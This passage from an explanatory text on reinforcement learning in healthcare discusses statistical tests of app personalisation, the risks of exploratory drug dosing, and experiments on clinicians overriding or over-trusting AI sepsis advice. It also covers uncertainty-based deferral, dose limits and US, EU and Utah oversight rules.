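Ghosh and colleagues propose a test that starts with a score for how striking a plot is. They then simulate the users with a model without the supposed pattern, for instance one where step-count variation makes no difference to the benefit of a suggestion. They run the learning algorithm on these simulated users many times and score each run. If the real score is no higher than many of the simulated ones, the apparent personalisation may be due to chance. The same method can test one user's plot or the number of users with striking plots.

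Trella and colleagues applied this test to 16 states in the Oralytics trial, with 500 simulated trials for each. In some states, the learning was real:

- In the evening, the app learned that a prompt helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before.
- In the morning, it learned that a prompt did not help people who had been brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app the day before.

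The estimated benefit rose fairly steadily during the trial for poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts and had not opened the app. But simulations with no benefit in that state produced very similar curves, so the app had probably learned nothing there.

The test only checks whether the algorithm's randomness could have produced the pattern, and it relies on a simulation that describes the users reasonably well. Because Oralytics used one model for all users, the results concern states and not the needs of individual people. They also don't show that the app improved brushing overall, since everyone in the trial used it. Trella and colleagues planned a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, to start in spring 2025.

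### Prompts and doses

An unnecessary prompt about toothbrushing distracts someone for a moment. Even if half of Oralytics' prompts had been useless, each person would have received at most 70 such messages in ten weeks. The worst likely result is that someone stops using the app. An unnecessary dose of insulin can cause a seizure, and the patient cannot ignore it as they could a message. Injected insulin also keeps working for hours, so even if the next glucose reading reveals the mistake, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

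Results from the apps also suggest that a drug policy might learn little despite that risk. Oralytics made about 10,000 randomised decisions, each followed by a measured result within hours, yet in some states its apparent learning was indistinguishable from chance. In sepsis, each patient provides only one final outcome, so an algorithm that explored different doses would expose many patients to doubtful ones before it could identify which were better.

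Some exploration with medical treatment may still be acceptable. The brain stimulation study varied treatment at random, but only within a range that each patient already tolerated, and experts were present and the strength could be changed two seconds later. Drug treatment seldom allows all these precautions. Ordinary randomised trials assign drugs by chance, but they compare a few treatments that doctors already consider reasonable, in consenting patients, and an independent committee can often stop them early. An online algorithm for drug doses would need at least the same protections, and the success of an app that sends reminders does not justify relaxing them.

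## Human oversight: experiments with clinicians and the rules in force

A patient's treatment depends on both the program's advice and the clinician's response to it, as in the insulin trial, so a test of the policy alone cannot predict that treatment. Zhao points out that even an accurate program can do harm if staff trust it too readily or tire of its alerts. Evaluations should therefore record how the advice appears on screen, how clinicians can override it and how long they take to respond.

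### When the pair does worse than the doctor alone

The safety of a clinician and an AI system working together depends on how often the system gives bad advice, how often the clinician catches bad advice and how often the clinician rejects good advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured the last two in a simulated intensive care ward. Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations but also 29% of safe ones.

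Suppose that 10% of a program's recommendations are unsafe, and that a doctor working alone gives an unsafe dose in 2% of decisions. A doctor who stops the advice gives their own dose instead, with the same 2% risk. With the rates from the simulation, 1,000 decisions would turn out as follows:

| | Decisions | Unsafe doses given |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice, followed | 17 | 17 |
| Unsafe advice, stopped | 83 | 1.7 |
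| Safe advice, followed | 639 | 0 |
| Safe advice, stopped | 261 | 5.2 |
| **Doctor and program together** | 1,000 | 23.9 |
| **Doctor alone** | 1,000 | 20 |

The pair gives more unsafe doses than the doctor alone because the doctor, despite catching five out of six bad recommendations, also rejects some safe ones. If the doctor had followed all the safe recommendations, the total number of unsafe doses would have been 18.7. At the simulation's rates, the pair is safer than the doctor alone only if fewer than about 8% of recommendations are unsafe.

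This calculation spreads the doctor's own mistakes evenly over all patients. If all 20 mistakes occurred among the 100 patients for whom the program also gives unsafe advice, the doctor and program together would give about 34 unsafe doses. The program would then prevent no mistakes, because its advice would be safe only for patients whom the doctor would have treated safely anyway.

Some evidence suggests that doctors and programs struggle with the same patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that finds the 100 most similar cases in the records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The program does not use RL, but it gives the same kind of advice as an RL system. By weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients, its policy scored 3.0 points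 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.6). Where plausible treatments varied widely, the difference was −1.4 points (−4.2 to 1.8). On six difficult cases, always following the program would have given the choice experts rated best in 32% of decisions, compared with 47% for doctors without advice.

The example also counts only unsafe doses. A program could still do good overall if its safe recommendations were better than usual care, but in sepsis that benefit has so far been estimated only from patient records.

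### How far the advice moves doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed the next hour's fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for twelve patients under four conditions: with no extra information, with the range of doses other doctors had given patients in the same state, with the AI Clinician's dose, or with that dose and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

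| Information shown | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Over four hours, 90 mL per hour is 360 mL. Only the changes with the AI Clinician's dose were statistically significant. The figures are absolute differences between groups of different doctors, so part of each is due to chance. They also don't show whether the new doses were better, since nobody knows the correct dose for these patients.

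When the program's suggested dose was lower than what doctors chose unaided, their prescriptions became more similar, but when it was higher, their prescriptions varied more, presumably because some doctors followed the suggestion and others refused it. Doctors' attitudes to AI did little to predict how closely they followed the program.

The earlier study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) examined what doctors do with such advice. The researchers retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients and showed its recommendations to 24 clinicians from one American hospital system, who thought aloud while treating four patients each. The researchers chose moments when the program's recommendations differed from what most doctors had done. Participants decided whether to raise, lower or keep each treatment. Their decisions fully matched the program's recommendations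 42% of the time when they could see them, compared with 33% when they could not.

Seven of the 24 participants ignored the program throughout, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either followed it completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They accepted the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor, changed the amount, or postponed one of the two to see how the patient responded. One participant decided to start a vasopressor as advised, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and added some.

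These compromises are a problem for evaluation. With advice, participants' agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made unaided fell from 63% to 50%. Yet of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the program's recommendation. The advice moved participants away from usual care, but usually not all the way to the learned policy, and off-policy estimates for usual care or the learned policy don't measure how well a mixture of the two works. The numbers are small, and these shifts were not statistically significant.

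Some of the resistance came from how researchers had set up the RL problem. The program's third level of fluid was 75 mL over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several doctors would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours and wanted to reassess the patient after one or two hours. Eleven wanted a bedside test, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. The program had no access to these tests, so a doctor who overrules it after doing such a test may be acting on better information.

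### Explanations

Explanations improved clinicians' opinion of the advice but did not change their decisions. In the 2023 study, a chart of the five measurements behind the program's assessment of the patient raised ratings of usefulness by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but agreement with the program stayed at about 42%. Every participant saw the versions in the same order, starting with the least detailed, so familiarity may explain some of the rise. In the larger experiment, with 86 doctors, showing an explanation with the recommended dose had no more effect than showing the dose alone. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to whether they followed the advice.

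Part of the reason may be that the explanations in both experiments described why the program had assigned a patient to one of its 750 states, but not why a dose should work in that state. One clinician wanted to know why a low value on a kidney test would be a reason to start fluid instead of a vasopressor. The low value was only a typical feature of the group to which the program had assigned the patient, not a reason for either treatment.

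Festor and colleagues used richer explanations, including how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives and how that dose would change predicted mortality. They also fitted doctors with eye-tracking glasses and got usable data from 19 of them. Doctors looked at the program's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

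### Deliberately unsafe advice

That simulation comes closest to a real ward. Each of 38 doctors examined six simulated patients. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse from the research team. The doctors prescribed doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. Then they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. The researchers had written all six recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and raised blood pressure.

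Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose. Requests for help rose from 40% before the advice to 57% after an unsafe recommendation. Junior doctors asked for help more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), so a ward that relied on juniors to check the program would also need a senior doctor available at night.

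Advice can influence what doctors prescribe even when they reject it. Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of trials. The average vasopressor dose changed by 0.01 µg per kg per minute after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, which is the full width of the lowest dosing band in the sepsis problem. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse also followed a script to argue against the doctor's decision. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe dose that they had just stopped.

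The 83% is probably higher than a real ward would achieve. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the result. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels when the cases were piloted. A learned policy is more likely to recommend something moderately wrong, which is harder to spot. Participants also had no time pressure and knew that the program had never been tested prospectively. One in three recommendations was unsafe, which might have made participants unusually suspicious or, after a while, used to strange advice.

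### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. It can be much stronger than the sepsis simulation suggests. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

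If intensive care doctors caught unsafe doses only 46% of the time, the doctor and program in the worked example would together give about 60 unsafe doses per 1,000 decisions, three times as many as the doctor alone. The program would make care safer only if less than about 2.6% of its recommendations were unsafe. Reading mammograms and choosing drug doses are different tasks, but the order of events matters for dosing too. A good program will usually be right for weeks before its first serious mistake, and by then staff may have stopped checking.

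Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using and checking AI. They diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT, which about 70% used, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three sound cases were unaffected, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed help was worse than none. It also tested diagnosis with a language model, not dosing by an RL policy.

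Clinicians also sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement. People who know a task well and can check the answer themselves seem less likely to accept incorrect recommendations. Experts often disagree about the right dose for sepsis, so they have little to check a recommended dose against.

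### A blinded rating of Delphi

In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) present an RL system for sepsis that combines Q-values with written rules, such as giving a medium dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. A language model then writes an explanation for each recommendation. Eight intensive care doctors rated treatment decisions at each step for 50 patients without being told whether Delphi or the original doctors had made them.

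| | Delphi | Original doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the raters would adopt | 83.75% | 78.00% |
| Safety (1–7) | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.78 |
| Ease of understanding (1–7) | 5.40 | 4.96 |
| Time spent on each decision | 12.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

Raters who turned Delphi down most often said that it had left out a key factor (30%) or that its plan seemed too simple (25%). In a second blinded comparison, Delphi scored slightly higher than an RL system without explanations, with 4.0 against 3.8 for safety. Delphi's own safety score was a point lower than in the first comparison, a drop twice as large as its lead over the doctors. Such scores evidently depend a great deal on the cases and on what Delphi is compared with.

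Tao and colleagues interpret the longer reading time as a sign of reflection, but raters may only have had more to read. If the original doctors' decisions came without a written explanation, raters could also have guessed which decisions were Delphi's, and fluent text could have raised Delphi's scores for safety and trust as well as for clarity. Twelve seconds is little time to judge a dose, and doctors in the 2026 sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. However, Delphi's raters may already have known the patient from earlier steps.

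A more basic limit of rating written advice is that the raters saw only the record, while the original doctor had also seen the patient. If that doctor held back fluid because an ultrasound scan showed a failing heart, and the scan was not in the record, the decision would look like a mistake and Delphi's extra fluid would look sensible. The raters also followed each patient's course under the original treatment, so they could not see what condition the patient would have been in after Delphi's earlier doses. Raters who said they would adopt a dose also did not have to give it, watch the blood pressure and decide what to do next.

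### One treatment or several

The set-valued policies described earlier return several treatments when the data do not show which is best. This should encourage doctors to use their own judgement, since they have to choose. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a similar idea in a 2026 experiment that randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice from the same program. Each physician reviewed four to six difficult cases, including one without advice. Five experts had already rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case.

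| Advice | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid, although always following it would have given poor results. Doctors who saw a poor recommendation often seem to have moved only part of the way towards it, for example by accepting the fluid and adjusting the vasopressor, and these neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be good. The researchers suggest that a simple recommendation made doctors reconsider the patient, while a list drew their attention to the options on it. One participant complained of "opposing recommendations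 with similar confidence".

This is evidence against the idea that offering several treatments protects doctors from bad advice. Doctors who saw several options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the same treatments without advice, and they were about as likely to do so when the options were poor. The list of treatments to avoid also caused harm when it wrongly included good treatments, as the share of doctors who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The dead-end method described earlier could have the same problem, because it is meant to warn doctors away from dangerous treatments and let them choose among the rest.

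The experiment did not test set-valued policies. Its program ranked treatments by raw death rates among 100 similar cases, so a rarely used treatment could make the list by chance. A set chosen using statistical evidence that the treatments are nearly equal might mislead doctors less. The advantage of partial acceptance may also be specific to these six cases, since it depends on good treatments being next to the bad one the program recommended. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), another sepsis study, found that clinicians resisted advice on decisions they considered routine, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all, and were more open to advice on how much fluid to give. Offering several options may help most when the doctor already sees more than one reasonable course.

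### Asking for help when uncertain

A program can also decline to recommend anything and ask for expert review, which may make it more useful than one that always answers. Zhao argues that a program should act on a measure of its uncertainty by deferring, collecting more information or offering fewer actions.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, describe one way to do this. Five neural networks each estimate the Q-value of every treatment. For each treatment, the program divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the size of their mean:

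$$\text{CV}_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a| + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The program takes the largest ratio over all treatments and uses the function tanh to compress it to a scale from 0 to 1. If the compressed value exceeds 0.2, the program requests expert input. For example, if the five networks' estimates of a dose's value are 78, 80, 80, 80 and 82, the ratio is 0.02 and the program does not request input. If the estimates are 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120, the ratio is 0.40, which tanh turns into 0.38, so the program requests input.

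A program that is confidently wrong will not refer the decision to a clinician. Disagreement among networks trained on the same records reveals a shortage of data, but not an error in the data. In the earlier example of confounding, the records suggested that a low dose for everyone would raise survival to 84%, when in truth it would stay at 75%. Five networks trained on those records would all estimate about 84%, and with more records their estimates would be even closer together.

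The formula's second weakness is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the networks give a dose an average value of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, on a scale where survival scores 100 and death 0. The ratio is 0.125, and the program does not request expert help. If survival scores 0 and death −100, the same dose has a value of about −20, the ratio is 0.5, and the program requests help. Apart from small effects of discounting, both scales lead to the same treatment choices, so an arbitrary choice by the developer determines whether an expert sees the patient. The largest ratio may also belong to a treatment that nobody was going to recommend.

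Qin and colleagues designed these requests mainly to collect labels for further learning. The program collects uncertain cases into a batch, then sends the expert a varied selection of them. This is an efficient way to train a model, but a patient in shock cannot wait for the batch to fill. The researchers tested the system only on artificial patients with ten measurements and five possible treatments, so its effect on real doctors' workload and attention is unknown.

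### Hard limits on dose

Qin and colleagues also put a separate safety gate between the policy and the patient. It checks vital signs, maximum doses and drugs that must not be combined, and substitutes a cautious treatment when a check fails. If oxygen falls critically low, the gate makes this substitution and calls an expert, regardless of the networks' confidence. The gate works even when the program gives a wrong answer with high confidence, provided that someone foresaw the danger and wrote a rule for it.

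Delphi uses softer rules, which apply by degree. If a patient's blood pressure counts as low to a degree of 0.9 and lactate as high to a degree of 0.7, the rule for a medium dose of vasopressor applies to a degree of 0.63, the product of the two. Delphi multiplies this by a learned weight, such as 0.8, and balances the result, about 0.50, against the Q-values. Such rules can guide a policy, but they do not replace an absolute limit, because a high enough Q-value might outweigh them.

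*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined hazards for the AI Clinician in terms of specific clinical situations. This is safer than setting a single maximum dose, which doesn't prevent a dose that is too low or a vasopressor from being stopped too suddenly. However, an unusual patient may need a dose outside strict limits, so a doctor must be able to go beyond them even if the program cannot.

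Limits on extreme doses add less protection when doctors also review the recommendations, because both catch mostly the same mistakes. Suppose that 60 of the 100 unsafe recommendations in the worked example are extreme and 40 are moderately wrong, and that doctors stop 95% of the extreme ones and 65% of the moderate ones. The overall rate is still 83%. Of the 17 that get through, three are extreme and 14 are moderate, so a perfect limit on extreme doses would remove only three more.

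### US rules on reviewable advice and planned changes

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional and let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation. It must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing.

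A program that recommends doses in septic shock would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the FDA considers that a professional making a time-critical decision may not have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, but only where a single option is clinically appropriate, and in sepsis several usually are. The experiments also raise doubts about the exemption's logic, because doctors in the simulation looked at the explanation for an unsafe dose no more than they looked at the explanation for a safe one.

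When a developer significantly changes software that the FDA does regulate, the software normally needs a new review, which would make a policy that keeps learning impractical. In December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on **predetermined change control plans**. In such a plan, a developer describes the intended changes and how it will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan may cover automatic updates, but the product must keep its intended use.

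Rules that allow an RL policy to change make it more important that the test in the plan is sound. An algorithm that predicts a diagnosis can be checked against later diagnoses, but there is no similar record of correct doses for checking a retrained dosing policy. If the test is an off-policy estimate with an effective sample size of a few patients, an update could pass while making treatment worse.

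### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, a group that would normally include software that recommends treatment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

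The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the oversight duty does not yet apply to a sepsis system in December 2026, although European medical device law already does.

Given the evidence, awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI critically, and errors in the advice still lowered their scores. A hospital could meet a duty to train its staff and still not know how many bad doses they catch. It could find out by occasionally running simulated cases that include clearly unsafe recommendations, like those Festor and colleagues used.

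### Staged review in Utah

Regulators can also reduce supervision step by step as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Reports do not describe the system as RL, but its supervision is a useful model. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check only a weekly sample.

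The numbers suit a low-risk treatment. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could still be as high as 0.6%. Weekly samples are even less likely to catch rare problems. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would find an error in fewer than one week in five. Reviewers may also become less careful after approving dozens of sensible prescriptions in the early stage, as the radiologists did after ten correct suggestions.

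A patient can stop using an acne cream if a reviewer objects the next day. But a vasopressor dose acts within minutes, so switching from prior approval to later review in a similar scheme for sepsis would expose patients to irreversible harm. The scheme would have to keep requiring a doctor's approval before each dose, and use the early patients to measure how often doctors catch the program's mistakes.
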